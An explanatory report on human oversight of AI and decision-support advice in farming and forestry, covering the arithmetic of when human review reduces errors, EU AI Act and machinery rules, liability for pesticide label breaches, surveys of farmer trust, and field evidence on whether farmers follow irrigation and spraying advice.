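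| The person knows what to do | A new worker gets an alert about a cow but no instructions |
| The person is able to do it | The alert arrives at the end of a 14-hour day |
| The person has the right intentions | A farmer exceeds a nitrogen limit that protects a stream |

Explaining a recommendation does not always help people notice that it is wrong. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, and they chose less accurately when they saw a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. Perhaps the most harmful assumption is that oversight makes up for defects, because a company can use the promise of a human check as an excuse to test its product less. The EDPS gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, whose providers expected cancer doctors to catch its errors, although many of the doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding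 to challenge it.

The EDPS wrote mainly about systems that make decisions themselves, but it recommends that where people rely heavily on software's recommendations, organisations treat the software as if it were acting autonomously. Its list works better as a set of questions to ask about a tool than as evidence that oversight usually fails, because the EDPS gives examples of failures without estimating how common they are.

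### When review lowers the number of errors

Whether review helps is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *s* of the right ones, meaning that she replaces a right decision with a wrong one. Without her, the error rate is *e*. With her, it is

*e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *s*.

Review therefore lowers the number of errors only if

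*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *s*.

In an invented case, 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. A reviewer corrects 60 of these, leaving 40, but she also wrongly changes 5% of the 900 correct ones, which adds 45 new errors. The total falls from 100 to 85, a small improvement given that she catches most of the errors and leaves 95% of the correct recommendations alone. If she wrongly changed 6.7% of the correct recommendations, she would add about 60 errors, cancelling out her corrections.

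The result depends heavily on how often the software is wrong. The next table keeps the same reviewer (*c* = 60%, *s* = 5%) and changes only the share of the 1,000 recommendations that are wrong.

| Wrong recommendations | Corrected | Spoiled | Errors after review | Break-even *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 180 | 35 | 155 | 25.7% |
| 100 | 60 | 45 | 85 | 6.7% |
| 40 | 24 | 48 | 64 | 2.5% |
| 20 | 12 | 49 | 57 | 1.2% |

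The farmer cuts the errors of a poor tool almost in half, but nearly triples those of a very good one. In general, a reviewer reduces errors only if *e* is greater than *s* / (*c* + *s*), where *e* is the tool's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *s* is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. For this farmer, the threshold is 7.7%. If an update makes the tool more accurate, a habit of overriding it that used to reduce errors can start to add them, even if the farmer's judgement has not worsened.

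*c* and *s* would probably change along with the software. People who rarely see errors may stop looking for them, which lowers *c*. They may also override less, which lowers *s*. Together, these changes could improve or worsen a reviewer's performance, so a company can't assume that performance measured on one version of a tool will hold for the next.

The participants in the used-car experiment described earlier failed this test. They rejected 39% of the wrong recommendations but also 28% of the right ones, which was above the break-even share of about 13%.

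A reviewer doesn't have to be more accurate than the software to reduce errors, but she does have to be right in cases where it is wrong. Suppose that 20 of the 100 wrong recommendations in the invented case are wrong because the field flooded, and a farmer overrides only for flooding. If she always recognises flooding, and a flooded field always makes the advice wrong, she corrects 20 errors and introduces none. That leaves 80 errors, fewer than the 85 left by the reviewer who caught three times as many. The farmer might do badly if she had to make all 1,000 decisions without the software, but she reduces errors here because she uses information the software lacks and otherwise accepts its recommendations.

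For the same reason, a second tool or a second person may add little. If an app misses mild brown streak on cassava and the farmer can't recognise it either, *c* is close to zero for those plants, however carefully she looks.

Correcting a recommendation is also harder when there are more than two options. If the software wrongly recommends spraying, the farmer can correct the error by rejecting the advice. But if it recommends 250 kg of nitrogen per hectare when the best rate is 170 kg, a farmer who notices the error could still choose a wrong rate, such as 60 kg.

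### When some errors cost more than others

Counting errors treats a wasted spray and a lost crop as equally bad. Let *A* be the average saving when the reviewer corrects a wrong recommendation, *B* the average loss when she spoils a right one, and *k* the cost of reviewing one recommendation. Review is then worthwhile only if

*e* × *c* × *A* > (1 − *e*) × *s* × *B* + *k*.

Suppose, using invented figures for a one-hectare field, that a needless spray wastes €40 and missing a useful one costs €150 in lost yield, after subtracting the price of the spray. If all 1,000 recommendations are to spray, the reviewer's 60 corrections save €2,400, but the 45 useful sprays she wrongly cancels cost €6,750. There are 15 fewer errors, but the farms lose €4,350, not counting the reviewer's pay.

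If all 1,000 recommendations say "don't spray", the costs are reversed. Her 60 corrections now save €9,000, and her 45 mistakes waste only €1,800. The net gain is €7,200, or €7.20 per recommendation. At €30 an hour, that pays for about 14 minutes of checking, which is enough to look at the weather record and a photograph, but often not enough to drive to the field and walk it.

A reviewer with the same skill can therefore be worth having for one kind of advice and not for the other. The value of the review also depends on whose costs are counted. If each spray did about €41 of additional harm to water and wildlife, reviewing the "spray" recommendations would roughly break even, because cancelling a useful spray would at least avoid that harm. The farmer herself would still lose money on the review.

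Averages can also hide rare, large losses. If one of the 1,000 recommendations would lead to a €50,000 loss, such as a rejected harvest, a 60% chance of catching it is worth €30,000. That would justify spending up to €30 on checking each recommendation, even if the gains and losses from the reviewer's other changes cancelled out. This is the best numerical case for checking irreversible decisions, but it depends on the reviewer having a decent chance of catching the harmful recommendation. She may not have that chance if she has just approved several hundred harmless ones.

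### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must also make sure that the people overseeing them are competent (Mondaq, *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

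Most farm and forest advice falls outside these rules. One way a tool can qualify as high-risk is through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes it as covering areas such as recruitment, credit, insurance, education, critical infrastructure, policing and migration. Agriculture and forestry are not on the list, so a tool that recommends a nitrogen rate or selects trees for felling is not high-risk under Annex III, even when a lot of money or forest is at stake.

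A forestry program could become high-risk under the EU AI Act if it also managed workers. Annex III includes systems for monitoring employees, evaluating their performance and allocating tasks, according to Mondaq. A program that recommends where to cut a stem would not qualify on that ground, but one that also ranked harvester operators by how well they worked might, and the law would then be protecting the operators.

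The other way an AI system can be high-risk is as a safety component of a product that is covered by certain EU laws, including those on machinery, and requires a third-party conformity assessment. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an AI system that selects areas of land for chemical spraying may be a safety component, even if its purpose is to save chemicals, because it could endanger people nearby. Systems for yield forecasting or irrigation optimisation in a drone or robot normally are not safety components, because their failure would not endanger anyone. The draft does not count purely financial loss as danger.

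The European Commission says that an add-on or remote service can also qualify, so how the software is delivered does not determine whether it meets the definition. An app that tells a farmer which week to spray seems clearly outside the definition. Software that sends a map of target areas straight to a sprayer is much closer to the boundary.

The European Commission published its draft guidelines in May 2026, before the EU amended the definition of a safety component in July. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, explains that software does not perform a safety function if its only purpose is, for example, user assistance or performance optimisation. The draft's spraying example may still hold, because it depends on the danger if the system fails rather than on the system's purpose. But a manufacturer would be unwise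 to treat the example as settled until the Commission finalises the guidelines.

The Omnibus also delayed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For machinery, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's Machinery Regulation under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. These must reflect the AI Act's own requirements, including those on human oversight, and must apply by 2 August 2028. Article 14 will therefore apply to a high-risk spraying robot indirectly, through machinery law.

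Some lighter duties apply to ordinary farm tools. Since 2 August 2026, users have had a right to know when they are interacting with an AI system, according to Legal 500, which matters for farm chatbots. Organisations that use AI must also take measures to help their staff understand it, so an advisory service whose officers use a chatbot would have to consider training them. Neither duty requires anyone to check a particular recommendation.

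### Supervising machines that drive themselves

Machinery law also contains rules on human supervision, though for a different purpose. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, is due to apply from January 2027. It covers autonomous mobile machinery, meaning machines that can move and work without constant control by an operator. This could include a robot that weeds or sprays a field.

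Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from it remotely. The information must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's movement and work, and alert her to present or impending dangers that require her to intervene. She can use the function to start or stop the machine, or move it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate in autonomous mode when the function is inactive.

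These rules protect people from the machine and have little to do with whether its farming decisions are good. A supervisor could stop a robot sprayer every time someone walked into the field and still let it spray 20 hectares of healthy wheat. She may lack the information to notice the mistake, because a screen can show where the machine is going without showing why it is spraying there.

### When a recommendation breaks the label

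If a chatbot recommends twice the permitted dose of a fungicide, or a product that the label does not allow on that crop, a farmer in the EU or the United States who follows the advice is still responsible for complying with the label. The EU's pesticide law, Regulation (EC) No 1107/2009, makes compliance with the conditions on the label part of proper use. The main US law, the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act, makes it unlawful to use a registered pesticide in a way that is inconsistent with its labelling, and neither law has an exception for farmers who followed an app's advice.

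The law is less settled on whether the software company must compensate the farmer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A person injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the company was careless. But the directive does not cover damage to property used only for professional purposes, which would normally rule out a commercial crop. A farmer who lost her harvest would have to rely on her contract with the company or on national law.

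In the United States, a claim for a damaged crop would usually depend on state law and the terms of the software licence. Gardezi and colleagues argue that existing agreements between farmers and technology companies do not properly establish who is responsible for what. A human adviser may have more at stake personally. California, for example, licenses agricultural pest control advisers, who can lose their licence for misconduct, a penalty that does not apply to an app.

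This leaves the farmer with most of the legal risk, but a breach of the label is also one of the easiest errors to catch. The permitted crops, maximum dose and waiting time before harvest are printed on the label or in the product leaflet. Comparing them with the recommendation takes a minute or two, and the farmer doesn't have to judge the disease model. If she reads the label correctly and overrides only advice that conflicts with it, she can correct nearly all such errors while rejecting almost no good advice.

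## Do farmers and crop advisers say they would trust AI advice?

Many farmers tell researchers they would rather take advice from a person than from AI, and crop advisers say they want tools they can adjust and correct. Most of these answers are about hypothetical tools, so they are better evidence of people's attitudes than of how they act on real recommendations.

### An adviser or an AI tool

In the most careful measurement, Massfeller and colleagues at the University of Bonn surveyed a representative sample of 250 German arable farmers in autumn 2024. They asked what the farmers would pay for wheat fungicide advice from a hypothetical human adviser or AI tool. They told the farmers that the adviser and the tool needed the same data and took the same time, but never showed them an actual recommendation.

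Each farmer used a slider to state a price three times. Each time, the adviser and the tool had past success rates of 85, 90 or 95%. A 90% success rate meant that in nine cases out of ten, following the advice exactly had given a better economic result than the farmer's previous management. The rate did not measure how much better the result was, or how costly the tenth case was.

A farmer who cares only about success rates would pay the same for equally successful advice from either source, while one with algorithm aversion would pay more for the adviser's. The researchers fitted straight lines to the answers, which in simplified form look like this:

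*D* = *b* × *L* − *a*

Here *D* is how much more the farmer would pay for the tool than for the adviser, and *L* is how many percentage points higher the tool's success rate is. She would pay *b* for each extra point of success, and *a* extra for a human when both perform equally. For a neutral farmer, *a* is zero.

The farmers also rated a series of statements, including 16 about anxiety over AI. In preliminary results from April 2025, more anxious farmers valued the tool less, relative to the adviser, at any given difference in success rates. The estimated effect of anxiety on the payment gap was −0.35, with a 90% probability of lying between −0.40 and −0.31. The estimated effect on farmers' stated intention to use such a tool was −0.56, but was much less certain (−1.03 to 0.00). Even farmers without AI anxiety were rather sceptical.

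The model estimated each farmer's anxiety partly from the payments, so some of the link between anxiety and payments results from the method. The study is therefore stronger evidence that farmers prefer a human adviser than that anxiety explains the preference.

### How much better would the tool have to be?

In a later analysis of the results, *Are Farmers Algorithm-Averse?* (Massfeller, Hermann and colleagues, 2025), the Bonn researchers found that most farmers would value the AI tool as much as the adviser only if it performed 11–30% better. If the two performed equally well, the tool would have to cost 21–56% less.

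The price estimate is based on choices that farmers actually faced. The software drew the tool's success rate at random, so the tool and the adviser would have had equal rates in about a third of the 750 choices. The performance estimate has much less support. The tool's largest lead over the adviser was 95% against 85%, which is 10 percentage points, or 11.8% of the adviser's rate, and random draws would have produced it in only about 83 choices. If "11–30%" means percentage points, the whole range is beyond what farmers saw, and if it means a percentage of the adviser's rate, everything above 11.8% is.

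Much of the range is also unreachable. The table shows the success rate the tool would need against each of the three advisers in the experiment.

| Adviser's success rate | Tool's required rate, if 11–30% is relative | Tool's required rate, if it is in points |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 94–111% | 96–115% |
| 90% | 100–117% | 101–120% |
| 95% | 105–124% | 106–125% |

Many farmers may never value a tool as highly as a good adviser, however accurate it is. Or the linear trend may not hold at larger leads, and a tool that almost never failed would persuade them. The experiment didn't include such a tool, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities. The safest conclusion is that a 10-point lead was at best barely enough for most farmers.

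A large required lead doesn't necessarily mean a strong dislike of AI, either. In the equation above, the tool and the adviser are worth the same when the tool's lead is *a*/*b*. A farmer who would pay €20 extra for a human needs a lead of 10 points if each point is worth €2 to her, but 20 points if each is worth €1. She might value each point less because 90% and 95% both sound good, or because she doubts the figures. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a review of economic experiments, describes a study in which people responded too little to changes in the accuracy of a machine's predictions. If farmers do the same, the 11–30% range partly reflects how they interpret success rates.

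### What a hypothetical payment can show

No farmer in the Bonn experiment spent any money. Researchers can make such bids real, as in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026). Its participants received a fixed sum and could bid part of it for help from an AI tool on a task that paid $0.50 if they succeeded. A computer then drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price rather than their bid and used the tool. The best strategy was to bid what the tool was worth to them, because a higher bid risked overpaying and a lower one risked missing a bargain.

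Hypothetical payments are still useful for comparisons. Because the success rates varied at random, the experiment can show how those rates affected what farmers said they would pay. If a farmer exaggerates both prices by the same proportion, the percentage discount the tool needs stays the same. The discount would change if she exaggerated only the adviser's price, perhaps out of loyalty. Most of the farmers had good to excellent experiences with their adviser over the previous five years.

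The payments cannot show how much farmers would spend in practice, whether those who bought the advice would follow it, or why farmers preferred the adviser. Massfeller and colleagues describe algorithm aversion as a cognitive bias, a stronger claim than the experiment seems to justify. Most of the farmers had had rather bad experiences with decision support software that did not use AI, so they had some reason to doubt a success rate of 95% on a screen. An adviser can also visit the field and answer questions, and farmers would find that hard to forget even though the instructions said everything else was equal.

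The Bonn researchers suggest several other explanations that they did not test. Farmers may fear that software will overlook what is unusual about their fields or ignore long-term risks. A visibly diseased crop can also damage a farmer's reputation. Most farmers in the sample believed that neither their colleagues nor their farming friends thought they should use an AI tool for fungicide decisions.

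Farmers may therefore be able to change each other's minds. The lead researcher's dissertation, *Farmers' Behavior and Policy Design in the Era of Smart Farming Technology* (Maßfeller, 2026), includes a separate survey of 313 German sugar beet farmers. Those who could see a technology in many nearby fields and talked to many farmers using it were the most likely to adopt it. But the survey was about adoption, and a farmer can adopt a technology because neighbours use it without learning when to distrust it.

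### What crop advisers want from a tool

Crop advisers help farmers with decisions about fertiliser, pests and irrigation, and they have a different stake because software could take over part of this work. Maaz Gardezi, who also led the earlier paper on trust and accountability in farm AI, surveyed more than 2,000 certified crop advisers in North America with his colleagues for a study published in 2026. According to the University of Vermont, whose researchers worked on the study, the advisers want AI to support their judgement, not replace them.

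The team used a discrete-choice experiment, in which people choose between hypothetical products that differ in several ways. One tool might be cheap but give the software company all the data, while another costs more and leaves the data with the user. Researchers can use many such choices to estimate how much each feature matters. This is more informative than asking advisers whether privacy is important, because almost anyone will say yes when they don't have to give up anything for it.

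The tools in the experiment varied in cost, accuracy, spatial precision, the data they needed and who owned that data. Cost and control over data were among the strongest predictors of which tools advisers would adopt. Advisers ranked tools far higher when users kept full or shared control than when a company had exclusive ownership. They also preferred tools that used satellite data and needed little manual input over highly accurate tools that required extensive data from the farm.

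That makes sense for someone with dozens of farms to visit, but a satellite image won't show how much nitrogen was in the manure a farmer spread in March. The adviser would have to notice the gap and correct the advice.

Advisers preferred tools that they could calibrate to local conditions and check in the field, and whose recommendations they could edit. But the university does not list these among the features that varied in the experiment, so it is unclear how much money or accuracy advisers would give up for them. In its summary, the university also does not report how strong the other preferences were. "Among the strongest predictors" could mean that advisers would pay a great deal to keep control of the data, or that they cared only slightly more about it than about accuracy.

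Advisers who were optimistic about AI were more willing to adopt tools that needed a lot of data, while those worried about privacy or misuse of farmers' data remained very sceptical. A tool designed for the average adviser might satisfy neither group.

Advisers' wish to edit recommendations is a good sign for oversight, but editing may protect their role as much as the farmer's crop. The experiment did not measure whether their edits would improve the advice. Farmers may see checking as a burden. Science Societies describes a survey of 312 farmers in which researchers listed the need to check recommendations in the field as a possible concern about decision support. The researchers classed 70% of the farmers as "apprehensive adopters", most of whom worried about security, cost and their own lack of knowledge.

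### Using AI without trusting it

Farmers who use AI do not necessarily trust it. In 2026 MorganMyers, an agricultural marketing firm, and the market researcher Ag Access surveyed 166 US producers, mainly about general tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini. 24% said they fully or somewhat trusted AI recommendations for their farm business, and 45% were uncomfortable letting AI influence real decisions, according to Iowa Capital Dispatch's *Survey shows farmers split on AI use in the fields*.

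Reports differ on how many of the 166 producers surveyed use these tools regularly. Iowa Capital Dispatch says that 48% of respondents use them at least weekly. All Ag News' *Farm AI Adoption Grows While Trust Questions Remain* says that 75% have used them, and that nearly half of those users do so at least weekly. The number of weekly users is about 80 if the 48% refers to all respondents, or about 60 (36% of the sample) if it refers only to those who have used the tools.

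On either count, many regular users do not trust the recommendations. Even if everyone who trusted AI used it weekly, at least half of weekly users on the higher count, and at least a third on the lower one, would not trust it. A farmer can let a chatbot draft a letter without trusting it to choose a fertiliser rate, and personal research and drafting was the most common use, at 49%. But 40% used AI for crop planning or planting decisions, where misplaced trust could cost them money.

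When the survey asked the producers what would increase their trust, 62% chose results from real farms, about twice the 30% who chose the ability to override AI suggestions. The figure for overrides may be low partly because these farmers are used to tools such as chatbots, whose suggestions anyone can already ignore.

These numbers are rough. Even if the 166 producers had been a random sample, the margin of error on the 24% figure would be six or seven points. The survey also included fewer than 40 agricultural retailers. Of these, 60% had little or no trust in AI recommendations for their business, but if four of them had answered differently, that figure would have changed by at least 10 points. MorganMyers represents agricultural industries, commodity groups and food companies, so it has a commercial interest in how farmers respond to new products. The results may still be right, but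 other surveys would help check them.

Some farmers may be reluctant to buy farm software for reasons that have little to do with trust. In another survey, reported by Fertilizer Daily (2026), 42% of farmers named high input costs as the main limit on their farm's financial health. The outlet argues that this helps explain why they are sceptical of paying for software sold as a way to cut a fertiliser bill by a few per cent. A farmer could believe that claim and still find the saving too small.

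### How dairy farmers want advice explained

Developers often hope that explanations will make people trust a recommendation, but they may misjudge which ones farmers want. *Perspectives on Explanation Formats From Two Stakeholder Groups in Germany* (Girmay and Möhrle, 2025) compared the views of 14 German dairy farmers with those of 13 people who work for dairy software companies. Both groups looked at a mock-up of a system that assesses a cow's risk of mastitis, a common udder disease.

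The mock-up explained its assessments in four ways: a short written statement, a set of rules showing whether each measurement was in the healthy range, a comparison of the cow with the rest of the herd, and a display of how her measurements had changed over time. Farmers rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood each format and how far they would trust a system that used it. The software workers guessed how farmers would respond. The table gives the median ratings.

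| Explanation | Understanding: farmers | Understanding: software workers' guess | Trust: farmers | Trust: software workers' guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written statement | 4.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Rules | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Herd comparison | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Changes over time | 4.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 |

The software workers most often chose the rules as the best format for farmers, with six of the 13 votes. Some who preferred the written statement assumed that farmers had little time and wanted only the essentials. The farmers themselves preferred the chart of changes over time, and most praised it because changes in an individual animal matter most for their decisions. One farmer complained that the written statement lacked detail.

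Yet the farmers gave the same chart by far the lowest trust score. Girmay and Möhrle could not explain this. Perhaps farmers find a chart useful because it lets them judge the cow themselves, without having to trust the system's conclusion. With only 14 farmers, a few unusual answers could also have produced the result, and the researchers warn that their sample is not representative.

If the first explanation is right, a trust score is a poor way to choose a format. A farmer who looks at the temperature record and doubts the alert is doing what oversight requires. A confident written statement might earn more trust but get less scrutiny. The study can't settle this because it included no deliberately wrong assessments to test which format helped farmers catch mistakes. Several farmers wanted to switch between formats, which seems sensible if they need a quick answer on most days and the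 full record when something looks odd.

### Is aversion general, or does it depend on the task?

Irlenbusch's review found that people respond to advice from algorithms very differently in different situations. He rejects both the view that people simply dislike such advice, which the Bonn results might suggest, and the view that they generally prefer it. The review covers experiments mainly from 2020 to 2026, most with real rewards, in areas such as hiring, investment and forecasting. He chose the studies selectively, so counting how many found aversion would prove little.

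Investors in one experiment cared more about returns than about whether a person or an algorithm managed their money, but they were slow to switch to the better algorithms because they had trouble telling skill from luck. Farmers have the same trouble when a dry spring makes a mediocre disease forecast look good. In another set of experiments, people followed poor advice more often when it came from an algorithm than from a person, and earned less as a result. The Bonn farmers said they would do nearly the opposite.

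Some apparent aversion to algorithms may be reluctance to give up control. Irlenbusch describes work in which people underused both human and AI agents, even when the agents were demonstrably better than them. Reluctance to give up control can't easily explain the Bonn results, because the farmer would have kept the final decision whether she bought advice from the adviser or the tool. It is a more plausible explanation for the crop advisers, since they wanted to edit recommendations.

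Experience and responsibility also affect how willing people are to rely on an algorithm. In one forecasting experiment, people became less averse to the algorithm as they saw how its results compared with their own. Time pressure made people more willing to rely on an algorithm because they became less confident in their own forecasts. In another study, experienced workers were more averse than others because they felt more accountable for the consequences of accepting bad advice. Irlenbusch argues that this aversion can be rational when someone has to answer for a system that she does not fully control.

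Fungicide advice for wheat has several features that seem to encourage aversion. The farmer learns slowly whether the advice was good, bears most of the loss if it was bad, and often already has a trusted adviser. We would expect less aversion in tasks with quick, clear results and no familiar expert. This prediction comes from other fields, because the Bonn researchers asked about only one task. The same farmers might respond differently to a tool that schedules irrigation.

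The word "AI" may also put people off. In a study that Irlenbusch describes, listeners valued AI-generated music as much as human-made music until they learned where it came from. Iowa Capital Dispatch reports that in a 2025 study by the agricultural company Syngenta, most farmers said that AI in agriculture felt "distant and alien", but found the term "digital farming" more relatable. Researchers could test the effect of the word by repeating the Bonn experiment with "disease forecast" in place of "AI tool". But a new name might not help much, because most of the Bonn farmers had already had bad experiences with ordinary decision support software.

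## Do farmers follow computer advice on fertiliser, water and spraying?

Field records are better evidence of whether farmers follow advice than surveys are, but few show both what the software recommended and what the farmer did. The best records show that farmers often apply more or less than the software recommended, and that some of these departures were probably improvements.

### A chatbot in a farming contest

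In the Testing Ag Performance Solutions (TAPS) contest in Nebraska, teams manage small plots for a season and compete on yield, profit and efficient use of inputs. A research group entered a team that used ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 language model. The researchers gave the model data on soil, weather and past performance and asked it for decisions from planting to harvest, according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* (2026).

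The largest of the 2024 contests, for sprinkler-irrigated corn, had 38 teams. TAPS's *Farm Management Competitions Report* lists eight decisions for each team: when to kill the cover crop, which corn to plant, how densely to plant it, which crop insurance to buy, how much nitrogen and water to apply, whether to spray insecticide, and how to sell the grain. University staff carried out each team's decisions on three randomly placed plots. Teams made some decisions repeatedly. For example, they could order up to 25 mm of water every Monday and Thursday from mid-June to mid-September, or about 26 times.

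The AI team's yield was in the top third and significantly above the average for farmer-managed plots. But the team used irrigation water less efficiently than average and did not come first for profit. The university says simple grain-marketing decisions, which people made rather than the AI, held back the team's returns. *AI Supports Smarter Crop Management* (2026), a Farms.com article, ranks the team seventh for yield in 2024, which would be in the top third only if the ranking was for the 38-team contest. The lead researcher, Nipuna Chamara, entered again in 2025 with AI that could look up current weather and market information, and won the yield category in a corn contest at Mead.

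These results don't compare AI with ordinary farming. The other teams also had soil moisture sensors, crop models and advice from seed companies, and the contestants in 2024 included students and government staff. One team a season is also a very small sample.

The researchers occasionally adjusted the AI's recommendations based on their knowledge of the context or in response to new conditions. The university does not list the adjustments, which could have ranged from slightly less water to a different variety of corn. The AI performed poorly when it lacked real-time forecasts, irrigation costs or information about variation within the field, and the researchers may have been filling those gaps. The yield therefore depended on both the AI and the people supervising it, and it does not show whether the adjustments helped.

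### Irrigation advice in southern Spain

Much better evidence on whether farmers follow advice comes from an irrigation district in the Spanish province of Córdoba. *Assessment of the Irrigation Advisory Services’ Recommendations and Farmers’ Irrigation Management* (Lorite, García-Vila and colleagues, 2012) compared the water that farmers applied with the advice of a public irrigation service on about 480 plots a season from 2003 to 2007. The service used a simple water-balance model without machine learning. It estimated how much water a crop would use, subtracted the useful rain, and assumed that the crop should never run short of water. A technician sent out the resulting schedule every week by bulletin, text message or phone. Every field with the same crop and irrigation system got the same schedule, whatever its soil or sowing date.

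The researchers took three or four water meter readings a season. They counted a farmer as following the advice if the season's total was within 20% of the recommended amount. The table shows the results for 2004/05. Some of the percentages were calculated as remainders.

| Crop | Applied less | Followed | Applied more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 21% | 54% | 25% |
| Garlic | 31% | 46% | 23% |
| Sugar beet | 40% | 46% | 14% |
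| Maize | 37% | 20% | 43% |
| Olives | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| All farmers | 43% | 37% | 20% |

Averages and season totals can hide how far farmers depart from the advice. Maize farmers applied 102% of the recommended water on average, yet only one in five was within 20% of the advice. Cotton farmers applied almost twice the recommended amount until mid-June, but 17% less from early August to harvest. Lorite and colleagues explain that farmers watch a young crop closely to keep it from drying out, and relax once it is established.

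The 37% is probably too high as a measure of reliance, because some farmers arrived at the same amount from experience or with their own soil instruments. The other 63% includes some farmers who did not know what the service offered, so it does not measure how often farmers overrode the advice.

The choice of season also matters. In 2004/05, which was extremely dry but had no special limits on water, the average amount farmers applied to cotton matched the advice. Two years later, under water restrictions, it was 43% of the advice. Weather can also change how closely a habit matches good advice. Melvin (2022), in *Study Reviews Farmer Irrigation Scheduling Tendencies in Central Nebraska*, found from soil water records that irrigators tended to overwater more in wetter years, which he attributed to habit. His follow-up, *Study Reviews Farmer Irrigation Scheduling Tendencies in Dry Years* (2023),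 found that many applied about the right amount in 2022, which was very dry. Those farmers would have appeared to follow a good scheduling tool's advice even if they had never seen one.

### Were the Spanish farmers wrong to depart from the advice?

Lorite and colleagues also ran a more detailed model that accounted for each plot's soil. For maize in 2004/05, it estimated an average requirement of 745 mm, compared with the 618 mm the service had advised. A farmer who applied 20% more than the service advised was therefore very close to the detailed model's figure. Among maize farmers, 43% exceeded the advice by more than a fifth, but only 27% exceeded the detailed model's requirement by that much. However, half of the maize farmers fell short of that requirement by more than a fifth, so many departures still look like mistakes.

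For olives, the service erred in the other direction and recommended too much water. In 2006/07 it recommended an average of 467 mm, compared with 187 mm from the detailed model, and farmers applied 122 mm. The farmers probably applied too little, but they were closer to the model's figure (65 mm below) than the service was (280 mm above). The service also assumed that cotton growers would stop watering around mid-October, a month later than in the detailed model, so a grower who stopped in September may have been right but still counted as under-watering.

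The researchers estimated that following the service would have raised the annual net benefit of irrigation by about €90 per hectare for maize and by €300 to €350 for olives and sugar beet. But it would have lowered the value of the extra crop per cubic metre of water. A farmer with plenty of water would therefore gain from following the advice, while one with a fixed allowance might do better by spreading the water over more land.

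Farmers had such an allowance in 2006 and 2007, averaging 2,500 cubic metres per hectare (250 mm of water) across the river basin. The service recommended 673 mm and then 739 mm for cotton, which a farmer with the average allowance could not apply to every field. Cotton growers mostly kept their land in cotton and gave each hectare less water, which cotton tolerates fairly well. Maize tolerates it badly, so farmers planted less maize and kept watering it at close to the recommended rate. Changes to EU subsidies also played a part. Both responses seem sensible, but only the cotton growers' response shows up as a departure from the advice.

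All of these yields and profits were calculated with the detailed model, which some of the same researchers had developed. They show where farmers' decisions differed from a better-informed calculation, but not what the farmers lost at harvest.

CropWatch's *Using Irrigation Scheduling Tools to Save Water Without Sacrificing Yield* reports a 2024 trial on Nebraska farms in which areas managed with a commercial scheduling tool used less water than areas managed by the growers. Yields and net returns did not differ significantly. Using less water helps conserve the aquifer, but these results give farmers little financial reason to follow the tool's advice.

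### When the equipment can't keep up

Some farmers depart from advice because they cannot carry it out. Many fields in Nebraska have a centre pivot, a long sprinkler arm that moves in a circle. In a project described in the Daugherty Water for Food Global Institute's *Climate Corporation project update* (2019), staff used models to calculate how much water crops needed, but often found that the pivot could not apply that much within a week. To apply the same amount of water, some pivots took 20 hours to complete a circle and others took up to 30. The staff concluded that they had to adjust the model's numbers to what was realistic in each field.

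Equipment also made a difference in Spain. Maize and cotton plots with sprinklers received on average 64% of the water they needed according to the detailed model, compared with 100% for maize and 82% for cotton on drip irrigation. The researchers suggest that better technology and better-trained farmers could explain the gap. A shortage of labour might also contribute, because workers had to move the sprinklers in the older systems by hand.

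### Spraying advice that few farmers open

Crop Protection Online is a Danish system that recommends pesticide treatments based on field observations, thresholds and data from field trials. Its developers cite more than 2,000 field tests in support of its recommendations. Yet only about 800 farmers used it, roughly 3% of farms with more than 20 hectares, according to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's 2007 evaluation, *Vurdering af Planteværn Onlines økonomiske og miljømæssige effekt*. The agency thought that 30 to 50% of farmers could use such a tool.

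This measures use, not how closely the 800 followed the advice. *Decision support systems*, by Jørgensen, Noe and colleagues, reports that advisers use the system widely, so many other farmers may have received its advice second-hand. The agency says that nobody had measured this indirect use, and that advisers' recommendations were usually more general than the system's advice for a particular field.

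More than 75% of the farmers who knew the system said they did not have time to inspect their fields in the detail it required. The savings were also small. After paying for the inspections, a farmer could save an estimated 137 kroner (about €18) per hectare on weedkillers in winter cereals and 54 kroner (about €7) in spring barley. A farmer with 20 hectares of winter cereals would save about €370 a year, and the agency warned that the extra planning could cancel this out.

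Distrust explains less of this than one might expect, since the agency found generally high confidence in the system's technical content. A preference for people did matter. Of the farmers unfamiliar with the system, 86% said they would rather talk to their local consultant than use something like it.

Farmers had little to gain from the system's advice on disease sprays, because trials that followed it used about as much fungicide as the average Danish farmer already did. This comparison does not show whether farmers sprayed on the right dates or in the right fields.

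The researchers then tested versions that needed less work, using regional disease reports and the farmer's memory of earlier weeds instead of a detailed inspection. Pesticide use was slightly higher with these versions, but that may be worthwhile if many more farmers use them. For example, if the simpler advice saved half as much per farm but ten times as many farms used it, the total saving would be five times as large. But the agency did not know how many more farmers would use the simpler versions, and did not expect them to spread widely in the following few years.

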